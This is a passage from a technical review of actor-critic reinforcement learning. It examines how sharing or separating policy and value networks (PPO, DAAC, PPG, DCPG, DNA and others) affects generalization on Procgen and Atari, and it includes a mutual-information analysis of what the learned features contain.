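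The gains varied widely between games. IDAAC raised the score on unseen levels from 3.7 to 18.5 in BigFish and from 5.2 to 23.3 in Plunder, but made almost no difference in CaveFlyer and Maze. In Ninja, the game used as the example, DAAC raised the score from 5.9 to 6.8 on unseen levels and from 7.3 to 8.8 on training levels. The gap between training and unseen levels grew from 1.4 to 2.0, so in this game DAAC seems to have improved learning in general more than it reduced overfitting.

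Raileanu and Fergus also tested two partial versions of DAAC. One kept the separate value network but gave the policy network a value head in place of the advantage head. It did worse than DAAC on unseen levels in most games, so a better critic can't explain the whole gain. The other kept a single shared network and added an advantage head. It also did worse, so predicting advantages doesn't offset the effect of the value loss on the torso.

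Raileanu and Fergus tested the argument most directly by redrawing each of 1,000 screens with ten other backgrounds. The features of DAAC and IDAAC changed less than those of PPO and Phasic Policy Gradient, which is consistent with the argument. Changes in the action probabilities showed no clear difference between the methods. Several Procgen actions do the same thing, which makes these changes hard to interpret, and Raileanu and Fergus call this part of the test inconclusive. The test therefore supports the claim that value training puts background information into the features, but not the claim that the policy acts on it. Raileanu and Fergus also say they lack a firm theoretical explanation of why predicting the advantage helps.

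### Giving the level's identity to the critic alone

A critic that can't recognize levels can also give actions advantages with the wrong sign. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) consider two environments that look the same to the agent. The first action is better in both, with a return of 1 rather than 0.9 in the easy environment and 0.2 rather than 0 in the hard one. A critic that can't tell the environments apart predicts their average return, which approaches 0.6 as the policy improves. The wrong action in the easy environment then gets an advantage of $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$, and the right action in the hard one gets $0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$.

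These errors cancel in the average update for a fixed policy, and in the simplified problem that Liu and colleagues analyse, the agent still learns the right policy. But individual updates keep pushing the policy the wrong way, so it can end up much worse when training is limited.

They tested a simple remedy: giving the current level's number to the critic but not the actor. The best version, with a separate value head for each level, raised average scores on unseen Procgen levels by 40.8%, and in the game Ninja from 3.39 to 4.39. In BipedalWalker, where a simulated two-legged robot crosses varied terrain, two versions raised the return on unseen terrains from 90.7, one to 155.6 and the other to 190.4. When the actor also received the level number, performance collapsed on both training and unseen terrains.

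These results strengthen the case for an asymmetry between the actor and the critic, because the same information helps the critic and harms the actor. Making the critic ignore the level would stop it from passing level-specific features to the policy, but the results suggest that it would also make the critic's advantage estimates less accurate.

### Why value training tends to memorize

The way critics learn may add to the problem. *Temporal-difference* training moves each prediction towards the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. If every prediction is too low by 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, every target is too low by 0.99, so the critic is trained on an error of only 0.01. If the predictions alternate between 1 too high and 1 too low, each target is off by 0.99 in the opposite direction from the prediction, so the critic is trained on an error of 1.99.

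Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise for a critic that stores one number per state. Take a pattern of errors in which the average error at the next state is $\mu$ times the current one. Temporal-difference training shrinks it as

$$e^{-(1-\gamma\mu)t}$$

An error that is the same everywhere has $\mu = 1$ and shrinks at a rate of 0.01, while one that flips sign at every step has $\mu = -1$ and shrinks at 1.99, about 200 times as fast. The critic therefore learns the differences between neighbouring states before it learns what they share. Training on complete returns removes both errors at the same rate. PPO normally falls between these two cases because its targets combine predictions from many later steps. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the rates become 0.17 and 1.03, a ratio of about 6.

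A neural network that learns sharp differences early can develop features that treat each state separately. Lyle and colleagues measured this by updating a network on one state at a time and recording how its outputs changed on the others. On Procgen, updates to DAAC's separate critic affected other states the least early in training, so it behaved most like a lookup table. The policy networks generalized the most between states. PPO's shared critic generalized more than DAAC's, apparently because the policy's gradients also shaped the layers they shared. Sharing may therefore bring memorized features into the policy while making the critic memorize less.

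Lyle and colleagues also trained new networks to copy the policies of trained PPO agents, without any value loss. The copies did as well as or better than the originals on unseen levels, with clear gains in five games including BigFish and Climber. Copying also gives the network a fixed target from the start, which could account for part of the gain.

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) reached a similar conclusion about value learning in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*. On three Atari games, an update towards the values of an already trained agent improved predictions for neighbouring moments more than ten times as much as a temporal-difference update did. In Ms. Pac-Man, gradients at neighbouring moments became more alike as $\lambda$ approached 1. Their experiments with policy gradients showed mostly weak trends, so the evidence directly comparing actors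 and critics comes mainly from Lyle and colleagues.

### Features that serve both

Many features that predict reward are also useful for choosing actions, such as the saw ahead in the platform game or the car immediately in front in Enduro. Distance to a goal can also do both. Suppose a coin worth 1 lies 20 steps to the left and a coin worth 1.5 lies 50 steps to the right, and the agent has time for only one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, going left is worth 0.82 and going right 0.91, so the agent needs both distances to choose well. In Ninja the goal is always to the right, so its distance affects the value but not which way the agent should go. A feature that predicts reward helps the actor when it affects some actions' returns more than others'.

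In *Analyzing the Sensitivity to Policy-Value Decoupling in Deep Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Nafi, Ali and Hsu (2024) compared agents whose actor and critic shared all 15 convolutional layers, the first 10, the first 5 or none. On unseen Procgen levels, sharing the first 10 gave the best typical score (the average of the middle half of runs), while sharing none gave a slightly higher average over all runs. Early layers tend to detect edges and parts of objects, which the actor and critic both need, and Nafi and colleagues think the policy also benefits from the value gradients that reach these layers.

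Plunder was the one game where only full separation worked. The player fires at enemy ships, and a bar at the top of the screen shows how much time is left. The bar is very useful for predicting how many points are still to come but is little help in deciding where to aim. Maps of the important image regions showed that a partly shared agent's policy focused on the whole bar, while the fully separate agent's policy focused on the end of the bar and the enemy ships. Nafi and colleagues suggest that value training drew the policy's attention to the timer. Their fully separate agent also had an advantage head and its two networks were trained in separate phases, so the timer may not explain the whole difference.

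## Which designs let value gradients into the acting network, and how well do they work?

An actor with its own torso avoids features that only the critic needs, but it has to learn to interpret images from the policy gradient alone, which is very noisy. Most designs in use try to keep the helpful part of value training and leave out the rest. They differ in which of the actor's layers the value loss can change, and when. At the extremes, the value loss either never reaches the actor or is the only loss that trains its image-processing layers.

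### Fully separate networks

*Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks* (2015) suggests that an actor and a critic may need similar image filters, so sharing their early layers could save computation and speed up learning. But an update to one network could then damage the other, so the paper's agents shared no layers.

In the largest early comparison, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks while varying over 50 design choices. Separate actor and critic networks did better on four of the five tasks than a single network with two linear heads. The researchers also varied the weight of the value loss for the single network. The agents received a short list of numbers, such as joint angles, rather than images, so there was little to gain from sharing layers between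 actor and critic. In language-model training, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) also found separate networks better.

Using separate networks for the actor and critic keeps their losses apart and also lets them train on different batches and for different numbers of passes, which a shared network more or less prevents. DAAC uses this flexibility, and *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* recently adopted its design, including the advantage head on the policy network.

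Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about fully separating the actor and critic networks on Procgen, where the agent sees only images. Differences in their training schedules may explain much of the disagreement, and the experiments on PPG show why schedules matter.

### Networks that share only their early layers

A compromise is for the actor and critic to share the first layers and then split. In the version that did well for Nafi and colleagues on Procgen, they share 10 of 15 convolutional layers, so the value loss still trains those 10. This version also did best in Crafter, a survival game with randomly generated worlds. On Procgen, the fully shared network was competitive only in CaveFlyer and Miner.

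Sharing five layers was worse than sharing ten, although it keeps more of the actor away from the value loss. Nafi and colleagues suspect that the actor's long unshared branch gets too little help from value training. They tested two fixes on four games. Training the policy and the critic in separate phases helped in most but not all of the games, and adding an advantage head to the actor's branch helped in only some.

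Partial sharing also takes less compute than full separation. A run took 3 to 5 GPU hours with partial sharing, 5 to 10 with full separation, and 3 to 4 with full sharing. The fully separate agents also needed 4 to 5 GB of GPU memory instead of 2.5 to 3 GB.

### How Phasic Policy Gradient works

In *Phasic Policy Gradient* (PPG), Karl Cobbe, Jacob Hilton and colleagues introduced an algorithm that alternates between improving the policy and training the actor's torso to predict reward.

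PPG has two networks. The value network supplies the predictions for computing advantages, as in any agent with separate networks. The policy network has a policy head and an *auxiliary value head* on the same torso. The auxiliary head exists only to train the torso through its errors. The algorithm never uses the head's predictions to choose actions or compute advantages.

With the default settings, one cycle goes as follows:

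1. The agent plays 256 copies of the game for 256 steps each, which gives 65,536 steps. The value network's predictions are used to compute the advantages and the value targets.
2. The policy network makes one pass over these steps in eight batches, training on PPO's clipped objective and the entropy bonus. The value network makes one pass on the value loss. The auxiliary head does not train.
3. The program stores the screens and their value targets, then returns to step 1. After 32 rounds the *policy phase* ends, with about 2.1 million steps in store.
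4. The program records the action probabilities that the policy now gives on every stored screen.
5. In the *auxiliary phase*, the policy network makes six passes over the whole store, training on a joint loss. The value network trains further on the same data. The program then empties the store and starts a new cycle.

The joint loss is

$$L^{\text{joint}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[(V_{\text{aux}}(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}})^2\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s_t),\ \pi(\cdot|s_t)\right)\right]$$

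The first term is the auxiliary head's value loss. The second penalizes changes to the policy. The KL divergence measures how far the current action probabilities have moved from the recorded ones:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Suppose the recorded probabilities for the screen with the saw are 5% left, 25% right and 70% jump. If value training shifts them to 5%, 35% and 60%, the penalty is about 0.024 (with the default $\beta = 1$), and its gradient pushes them back towards the recorded ones. The penalty and its gradient are both zero at the start of the phase, so the first value step can still move the policy, as in the linear example. The penalty starts to correct this shift at the second step.

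In each PPG cycle, the policy network takes 32 × 8 = 256 steps on the policy objective during the policy phase and 3,072 steps on the joint loss during the auxiliary phase. A shared PPO agent that makes three passes over the same data takes 768 steps, each combining the policy and value losses. PPG therefore keeps value gradients out of policy updates, but it trains the acting network to predict reward for four times as many steps as the shared PPO agent.

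### Which parts of PPG matter

Cobbe and colleagues found that PPG learned faster than a carefully tuned shared PPO agent in nearly every Procgen game. They then varied the number of training passes over the data. For the policy, one pass over each batch was nearly always best or close to best. Shared PPO had needed three, so they conclude that the additional passes had been helping PPO's critic rather than its policy. In the auxiliary phase, performance improved with more passes and levelled off at around six.

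Those passes train both the acting torso and the separate critic, so either could explain the improvement. To check, Cobbe and colleagues moved the critic's extra training from the auxiliary phase to the policy phase. This variant did only slightly worse than standard PPG. They believe that in Procgen the torso's features matter more than the better critic.

They also varied the number of rounds between auxiliary phases from 2 to 32. Frequent auxiliary phases hurt performance, which they suggest is because each phase disturbs the policy a little. But the number of rounds also determines how much data the auxiliary phase has to learn from, which is about 131,000 steps with 2 rounds and 2.1 million with 32.

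*PPG Reloaded* (2023) suggests that the data was what mattered. In its tests on all 16 games, PPG did as well with frequent auxiliary phases and few passes for the critic, provided that the penalty on policy changes stayed strong and the data stayed diverse. Garcin and colleagues repeated part of this study and also found that performance rose when value training on the actor's torso used larger, more varied batches, but not when it only used more gradient steps.

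The value targets that PPG stores can be up to 31 rounds old, so some of them describe an earlier and usually weaker policy. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a report on a Procgen competition, describes how one team fixed this by recomputing all the targets with the latest critic before the auxiliary phase, which made learning faster. The top two teams for generalization both used variants of PPG.

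PPG also works with one network. During the policy phase, a stop-gradient just below the value head lets the value loss train the head but not the shared torso. During the auxiliary phase, PPG removes the stop-gradient, and the value loss trains the whole torso. The single-network version did almost as well as the two-network one, and Cobbe and colleagues report that it took about as long to train as PPO, while standard PPG took about twice as long. PPG therefore keeps most of its advantage over PPO when the actor and critic share a torso and the value loss trains that torso in a separate phase.

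### Delaying the critic

Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, take the single-network version further. They argue that a critic trained on many levels gets little data from each and tends to memorize it. To test this they measured *stiffness*, the cosine of the angle between the value-loss gradients of two states:

$$\rho(s,s') = \frac{\nabla L_V(s)\cdot\nabla L_V(s')}{\|\nabla L_V(s)\|\,\|\nabla L_V(s')\|}$$

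If stiffness between two states is high, an update that improves the critic's prediction for one also tends to improve it for the other. If stiffness is near zero, the critic has to learn each state more or less separately. In PPG's value network, stiffness fell as the number of training levels rose.

Lowering the critic's discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995 and penalizing large predictions each raised PPG's average scores on both training and unseen levels. But in BigFish, the critic's predictions then levelled off too early, while the true values kept rising as the agent improved.

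Their algorithm, *Delayed-Critic Policy Gradient* (DCPG), restrains the critic by training it late. The policy and value heads share one torso throughout. In the policy phase, the network trains on PPO's policy objective plus the penalty

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[(V(s_t) - V_{\text{old}}(s_t))^2\right]$$

which keeps the value predictions where they were before the phase. In the auxiliary phase, the value loss trains the whole network on the stored data, and a KL penalty keeps the policy where it was. During the policy phase, some gradient from the value head still reaches the torso, but it only preserves old predictions and carries no new information about reward. Since the policy improves while the critic stands still, the predictions start out too low and catch up later in training. DCPG's critic was also stiffer than PPG's, so it probably memorized less.

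Moon and colleagues trained agents for 25 million steps on 200 levels of each game. The average scores on unseen levels, with PPO as 100, were:

| Agent | Unseen levels |
|---|---|
| PPO (shared network) | 100 |
| DAAC | 136.7 |
| PPG | 160.3 |
| DCPG | 184.5 |
| DCPG with dynamics prediction | 202.2 |

DAAC outperformed PPG in Raileanu and Fergus's tests, which used different settings for each game. Moon and colleagues used one setting for all the games, and this difference was enough to put PPG ahead.

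DCPG's lead over PPG comes mostly from two games. It scored 23.1 against PPG's 16.4 in BigFish, and 6.7 against 3.6 in Dodgeball. PPO scores only 3.4 and 1.9 in these games, so dividing by its score turns the gains into very large percentages, which account for about 22 of the 24 percentage points between the two averages. DCPG did slightly worse than PPG in CaveFlyer, CoinRun and Ninja. Moon and colleagues report that the improvement is also statistically significant on other summary measures, including ones that are less sensitive to a few extreme games. However, when Garcin and colleagues reimplemented both algorithms, their PPG did about 10% better than the original and their DCPG about 10% worse, and changes of that size would eliminate the lead.

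In another test, Moon and colleagues gave DCPG a second network for computing advantages and used the delayed value head only to train the actor's features. This version did better than PPG in the four games they report, so the delay seems to produce better features as well as a better critic.

The last row of the table adds a task unrelated to reward, in which a small extra network learns to tell whether a screen, an action and a next screen occurred together. The 18-point gain suggests that an actor's torso can benefit from several kinds of prediction, including reward prediction.

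### Copying the critic's predictions

The Dual Network Architecture (DNA) by Aitchison and Sweetser, like PPG, has two networks and a value head on the policy network. DNA trains that head to copy the value network's predictions, which are far less noisy than the value targets PPG uses, because those targets contain the randomness of individual episodes. This copying phase, called *distillation*, follows every round of play and uses only the newest data. As in PPG, a KL penalty limits how much the policy changes during this phase.

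Because DNA uses two networks, it can also choose separate settings for policy and value learning to suit the noise in each. The policy trains on batches of 2,048 steps and the critic on batches of 512. DNA uses $\lambda = 0.8$ for the advantages to reduce noise and $\lambda = 0.95$ for the value targets to reduce bias.

Aitchison and Sweetser removed these parts one at a time and measured the score on a set of five Atari games:

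| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| DNA | 252 |
| Without distillation | 226 |
| With policy batches of 512 | 195 |
| With $\lambda = 0.95$ for both | 191 |
| Basic shared PPO | 81 |

Without distillation, DNA has fully separate networks and still scores 226. Distillation raises that score by about 12%, though the batch size and $\lambda$ each matter more. The basic PPO agent scores 81, but it has a smaller network and none of DNA's tuning, so the gap between the two agents greatly overstates how much sharing a network hurts performance.

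In a small trial with one run per setting, training the policy network to match a random projection onto 16 numbers also beat no distillation. Training it to match the value network's internal features did worse than no distillation. The benefit may come partly from any steady prediction target, and copying everything the critic has learned seems to hurt.

On Procgen, DNA's average normalized score was 0.65, compared with 0.49 for Aitchison and Sweetser's PPO and 0.75 for PPG. Cobbe and colleagues' version of PPO had scored 0.58, so some of DNA's lead over PPO may come from a weak baseline. Aitchison and Sweetser expected PPG to do better than DNA because its large store holds data from many more levels.

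### The ordinary shared torso

Standard PPO with a shared network is the cheapest design, and usually the weakest in these comparisons, but tuning narrows the gap.

Aitchison and Sweetser probably made the fairest comparison on Atari. They doubled the channels in PPO's torso, giving it about as many parameters as DNA's two networks, and tuned both PPO and DNA. Over 57 games with the harder settings, the median score was 155% of human performance for PPO and 207% for DNA. With easier settings, PPO scored 224% and DNA 311%. Rainbow, an agent that learns action values and has no separate actor, scored 223% on the easier settings but took about 80 times as long to train as PPO.

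PPO did best with one pass over each batch on Atari but needed three on Procgen. In a shared network, giving the critic more passes also gives the policy more, so the number of passes is always a compromise between the two.

### Image encoders that only the critic trains

In the designs so far, the policy gradient always trains the actor's torso. In many agents that control simulated robots from camera images, the critic's loss trains the image layers instead, and a stop-gradient keeps the actor's loss out of them.

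In SAC+AE, an influential design that Denis Yarats and colleagues published in 2021, the actor and critic share a stack of convolutional layers, and each has its own layers above it. The critic's loss and an image-reconstruction loss train the shared stack. The actor's loss trains only the actor's own layers. Letting its gradient into the stack hurt performance, because each policy update then also changed the critic's predictions.

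DrQ, from the same year, replaces the reconstruction loss with random shifts of a few pixels in the training images, so only the critic's loss trains the convolutional layers. Its successor, DrQ-v2, keeps this arrangement but uses a different actor-critic algorithm. It learned to make a simulated humanoid walk from images alone.

An actor of this kind can use only the visual features that helped the critic. Unlike PPO's critic, these critics predict the return of a given action, $Q(s,a)$, so training encourages them to represent facts that distinguish good actions from bad ones, though this effect can be weak. In the earlier example, right and left are worth 5 and 4 on one screen and 105 and 104 on the other. If both screens and both actions are equally common, a critic that ignores the bonus of 100 has an average squared error of 2,500, and one that ignores the action has an error of 0.25.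 Learning about the bonus therefore reduces the loss ten thousand times as much as learning about the action, although only the difference between actions matters to the actor.

Despite this, the method works well, so state-specific value information in the features doesn't necessarily ruin a policy. The reverse arrangement also worked in Kachaev and colleagues' transformer experiments. Neither arrangement trains the same weights with two losses.

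### Agents with an explicit reward-prediction loss

Some agents train their features to predict individual rewards as well as the return. UNREAL (Jaderberg and colleagues, 2017) is an actor-critic agent with several extra tasks, one of which is to predict from three recent frames whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Because rewards are rare in many games, UNREAL picks the examples for this task so that about half contain a nonzero reward. The task trains the convolutional layers that the actor uses, but its output isn't used to choose actions.

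MuZero (Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2020) learns a model of the game that predicts rewards, values and good actions for imagined sequences of moves. The losses for all three predictions train the same internal state. The agent chooses moves with a tree search that compares them using the predicted rewards and values. Moon and colleagues note that a variant, MuZero Reanalyse, generalizes better on Procgen than agents that do not learn a model, though it needs a larger network.

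Dreamer (Hafner and colleagues, 2020) also learns a model, which compresses each image into a short internal state and predicts future states and rewards. The actor and critic take these states as input and learn from episodes that the model simulates. In the original version, the actor and critic losses do not change the model, so no value gradient reaches the features that the actor uses. Blocking value gradients does not keep reward prediction out of the acting network, because the reward-prediction loss still trains those features directly.

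### Why do the results on separate networks conflict?

Cobbe and colleagues found that PPO with fully separate networks trained far worse on Procgen than PPO with a shared one, and called sharing critical in these games. Garcin and colleagues, however, found that separate networks scored higher on both training and unseen levels. Because two torsos have twice as many parameters as one, they also trained both designs at several sizes, from 0.6 to 4.8 million parameters. The agent with separate networks still beat a shared agent with four times its parameters, so extra capacity does not explain its advantage.

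Garcin and colleagues cite Cobbe and colleagues as finding that fully separating the policy and value networks helps. But PPG, the method Cobbe and colleagues proposed, doesn't fully separate its two networks, because its auxiliary phase trains the policy network to predict value. Full separation did worse when Cobbe and colleagues tested it.

The two sets of experiments differed in several ways:

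| | Cobbe and colleagues | Garcin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | unlimited | 200 |
| Difficulty | hard | easy |
| Steps per game | 100 million | 25 million |
| Steps per round of play | 65,536 | 16,384 |
| Batch size | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Passes, shared PPO | 3 | 3 |
| Passes, separate PPO | none reported | 1 for the actor, 9 for the critic |

Both studies used the same general type of convolutional network, so architecture probably doesn't explain the difference in results. Batch size probably doesn't either. An actor with its own torso depends entirely on the noisy policy gradient, so it should benefit most from large batches. If gradients on Procgen are as noisy as those Aitchison and Sweetser measured on Atari, the policy gradient's noise would be about 2.4 times its signal in Cobbe and colleagues' batches and 4.9 times in Garcin and colleagues' batches. Separation should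 therefore have worked better in Cobbe and colleagues' earlier study.

The number of passes is a better candidate. Cobbe and colleagues describe tuning the shared agent, including its number of passes and value-loss weight, but they don't describe tuning the separate agent. If they left the separate agent at PPO's usual three passes, its actor got too many passes and its critic too few. Their PPG results support this, since a policy with its own schedule did best with one pass. DNA also did much worse on Atari with three or four policy passes.

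Garcin and colleagues' separate agent uses the same training schedule as DAAC. Adding DAAC's advantage head to that agent made no noticeable difference, so the schedule may explain more of DAAC's success than Raileanu and Fergus realized. Garcin and colleagues' test also controls for the number of parameters but not for the amount of training. Their separate critic made nine passes, three times as many as the shared one, and a shared network cannot match this without giving the policy nine passes too.

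The number and difficulty of the levels probably matter too. With unlimited levels instead of 200, a critic has little to memorize, so value training should give the actor more features that work across levels. Hard levels may also make visual features harder to learn from the policy gradient alone. But overfitting can't be the full explanation, because Garcin and colleagues' agents with separate networks also did better on the training levels.

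Training separate PPO on Cobbe and colleagues' levels with one actor pass and nine critic passes could distinguish these explanations. If it still fails, the levels caused the failure, but if it matches shared PPO, the earlier failure was mostly due to tuning.

Garcin and colleagues found that removing value training from the actor improved on shared PPO, but so did PPG and DCPG, which give the actor much more value training. They attribute this apparent conflict to differences in the training data. Shared PPO trains its torso to predict value on one fresh batch at a time, while PPG and DCPG use data from 32 rounds, which covers many more situations and so favours features that hold across levels. Consistent with this explanation, predicting how the game changes from one screen to the next also helped PPG and DCPG but not PPO in their experiments. The phases and the penalty on policy changes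 probably help too, since *PPG Reloaded* found that PPG needs a strong penalty.

### The designs compared

| Design | What prediction does to the actor's features | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Fully separate networks | No value or reward loss reaches them | Better than sharing on four of five robot tasks; conflicting results on Procgen |
| Partly separate networks | The value loss trains the early layers at every update | With 10 of 15 layers shared, close to full separation in most Procgen games, in about half the time |
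| PPG | The value loss trains the whole torso in separate phases, with a penalty on policy changes | 160 on unseen Procgen levels (PPO = 100) |
| DCPG | As in PPG, but on one network and with a delayed critic | 184.5 on the same test; a later reimplementation scored about 10% lower |
| DNA | The actor's torso learns to copy the critic's predictions after each round | Median of 207% of human performance on Atari, against 155% for PPO |
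| Shared torso | The value loss trains the whole torso at every update, together with the policy objective | Cheapest, and usually weakest in these tests |
| SAC+AE, DrQ | The critic's loss trains the image layers and the actor's cannot; SAC+AE adds image reconstruction | Learn robot control from images |
| UNREAL, MuZero, Dreamer | A separate loss trains them to predict individual rewards | A MuZero variant generalizes better on Procgen than agents without a model, with a larger network |

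## Does separating the actor from the critic remove reward information from the policy?

Garcin and colleagues found that on Procgen, the features of a PPO actor with its own network contained 37% more information about value than those of a network shared with the critic, even though no value loss reaches the separate actor's torso. This is probably because the critic changes which screens the agent visits, and those screens reveal more about future reward.

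### How to measure the information in features

Garcin and colleagues use *mutual information*, which measures how much learning one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, $p(x,y) = p(x)p(y)$, so every logarithm is zero and so is the sum.

Suppose half the screens in a game lead to a high return and half to a low one. A feature that always tells them apart carries one bit of information about the return. A feature that is right on 75% of screens carries 0.19 bits, and one that is right on 50% carries none.

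Mutual information counts everything about the return that some method could decode from the features, however it is encoded. A linear probe detects only what is encoded linearly. A high mutual information score therefore means that the return is decodable in principle, but a policy head with one linear layer may not be able to decode it.

Garcin and colleagues estimated these quantities from 4,096 steps of play on the training levels, sampled after training. Their method compares each step with its nearest neighbours. The estimate is high if screens with similar features also tend to lead to similar returns. They used the returns the agent collected, not the critic's predictions.

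Let $Z$ be the features of one screen and $Z'$ those of the next. The four measures are:

| Measure | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| $I(Z;L)$ | The features identify the training level $L$ |
| $I(Z;V)$ | The features predict the return $V$ |
| $I((Z,Z');A)$ | The features of two consecutive screens reveal the action $A$ taken between them |
| $I(Z;Z')$ | The features show whether two screens are consecutive or unrelated |

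Level information matters because it limits how badly an agent can overfit. If no value is larger than $D/2$ in size, the agent's average return on its $|L|$ training levels exceeds its average over all levels by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\; I(Z_A;L)}$$

where $Z_A$ stands for the actor's features. In Ninja the return cannot exceed 10, so $D = 20$. With 200 training levels and 2.5 nats of level information (about 3.6 bits), the bound is 3.2 points, compared with a measured gap of 1.4 for PPO. The bound only limits the gap from above, so an actor can carry more level information and still generalize well.

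The last two measures concern the game's dynamics. If both are as high as the game allows, the features have the *Markov property* while the agent follows its current policy. The next features then depend only on the current features and the action, not on earlier screens.

### What an ideal actor and an ideal critic would keep

Garcin and colleagues illustrate their theory with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The screen shows the specifications for the current level, the parts on the line and the part being inspected. The agent accepts or rejects that part and earns more for a correct decision than for a mistake. The episode ends when the agent accepts a defective part or, failing that, after the last part. Levels differ in their specifications and in the number and order of the parts.

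Suppose a correct decision earns a reward of 1 and a mistake earns 0, half the parts are defective, each level has ten parts, and later rewards are not discounted. Garcin and colleagues define ideal features as those that allow the lowest possible loss with the fewest distinct states.

An ideal actor then needs only two states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". Under the best policy, these states determine the action. They carry no information about the next part, so $I(Z;Z')$ is zero.

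An ideal critic needs one state for each possible value. The best policy classifies every part correctly, so a screen with seven parts left is worth 7, whether the current part is good or defective. The critic therefore needs only the number of parts left. Its states are also easy to predict from one another, because a value of 6 always follows a value of 7.

An actor with only the critic's features cannot follow the best policy. Those features are identical for any two screens with seven parts left, even if one shows a good part and the other a defective one, so the actor has to guess. Accepting and rejecting are each right half the time, but wrongly accepting a part ends the episode, so the actor does best to reject everything. It then earns 5 on average instead of 10. If defects were rare, accepting would sometimes be better, but the actor would still be guessing.

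As in Ninja, training the actor to predict value can also teach it to recognize levels. Only a level with at least ten parts has a screen worth 10, so a feature that tracks value also narrows down the level. The following identity separates this part from the rest:

$$I(Z;L) = \big[I(Z;V) - I(Z;V|L)\big] + I(Z;L|V)$$

The bracket is the *level-specific* information about value, which is redundant to anyone who already knows the level. If every screen in one level is worth 3 and every screen in another is worth 8, a value feature only identifies the level. If each level has equal numbers of screens worth 3 and 8, the same feature gives no information about the level, so its value information is entirely *level-invariant*.

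Even an ideal actor's features usually carry some level information. If one level has unusually many defects, the "reject" state is more common there.

Garcin and colleagues conclude that a shared network generally can't have features that are close to ideal for both the actor and the critic. This conclusion depends on their requiring ideal features to use as few states as possible. A torso with 20 states, one for each combination of "accept" or "reject" and the number of parts left, would let both heads reach their lowest loss. Real torsos have hundreds of features and may have room for both kinds of information. The example is more convincing as an account of which features each loss favours when capacity or training time is short.

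### What the networks contained on Procgen

Garcin and colleagues trained PPO, PPG and DCPG with shared and separate networks. For PPO, Garcin and colleagues report these changes relative to the shared network:

| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Training level | −20% | +35% |
| Value | +37% | +41% |
| Action taken | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two screens are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

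Three of the four rows match the assembly line. The separate critic carries about 1.7 times as much information about the level as the separate actor, and less than half as much about the action. Garcin and colleagues found similar specialization in the other two algorithms and in simulated robot control with distracting background videos.

The training schedule may account for part of the drop in level information. The separate actor trained for one pass over each batch instead of three, so it had less opportunity to memorize levels.

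In the value row, the separate actor's features on Procgen carry more value information than the shared network's, and only about 3% less than the separate critic's, even though the separate actor never trains on a value loss. This differs from the assembly-line example, where an ideal actor does not need to know how many parts are left.

The −96% is hard to reconcile with this. Neighbouring screens in an episode lead to nearly the same return, so we would expect features that predict the return to be related across those screens. The estimation method may miss relationships between two long lists of numbers. Garcin and colleagues note that it sometimes underestimates the information in high-dimensional observations. The value and level measures compare the features with a single number or label, so they are probably more reliable.

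Preserving the game's dynamics doesn't seem to help in itself. The sum of the last two measures showed no significant correlation with performance.

### Why would a separate actor carry more value information?

With separate networks, the critic can influence the actor only through the advantages. Garcin and colleagues consider two ways this could add value information to the actor's features.

- **Data collection:** The advantages change the policy, and the policy determines which screens the agent sees. If those screens reveal more about the return, the actor's features will too, even if its torso is no better at extracting the information.
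- **Transfer through the advantages:** The critic's predictions go into the advantages, so training on them could teach the actor's torso to extract the same information that the critic extracts.

To tell these apart, they compared the information in the features with the information in the screens themselves, $O$. They call the ratio the *compression efficiency*:

$$C(Z;V) = \min\left(\frac{I(Z;V)}{I(O;V)},\, 1\right)$$

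If the screens contain 0.60 nats of information about the return and the features contain 0.54, the efficiency is 90%. Better data would raise both numbers and leave their ratio about the same, while transfer would raise the ratio.

The efficiency was 89.3% (standard error 2 points) for the shared network and 90.1% (standard error 4 points) for the separate actor. Combined with the 37% rise in the features, these efficiencies imply that the separate agent's screens contained roughly 36% more value information than the shared agent's.

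The share of level information that the actor extracted fell from 65.2% to 52.3%, a relative drop of 20% that matches the drop in the total. We would expect this match because the policy doesn't affect which level is played, so the screens should contain about as much level information in both agents. The separate actor's torso therefore extracts less level information, whereas its extra value information comes from the screens.

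The shared network already extracted 89.3% of the available value information, so better extraction could have added at most 12%. If these estimates are roughly right, most of the 37% must come from the data. This limit also makes a small amount of transfer hard to detect.

Experiments that changed only the critic's training give stronger evidence. In one, Garcin and colleagues trained the critic with an extra objective called MICo, which arranges the features so that the distances between them reflect differences in value. In most cases the agent then visited screens that contained more value information, although the actor's objective had not changed. The share of this information that the PPO actor extracted rose from 90.1% to 93.9%, a change within the error. When the critic learned to predict the game's dynamics instead, the screens usually contained more information about the actions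 taken.

Skill could be another explanation. Separate PPO plays better than shared PPO, and a better player dies less often by accident, so its returns may be easier to predict from the screen. But adding MICo to the critic made agents play worse while their screens contained more value information, so skill can't be the only explanation.

With MICo on the critic, the actor extracted 60.4% of the level information, compared with 52.3% without it, although the screens did not reveal the level noticeably better. The critic passed only advantages to the actor, so training on them may have made the actor's torso slightly better at recognizing levels.

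### How a critic can change which data the agent collects

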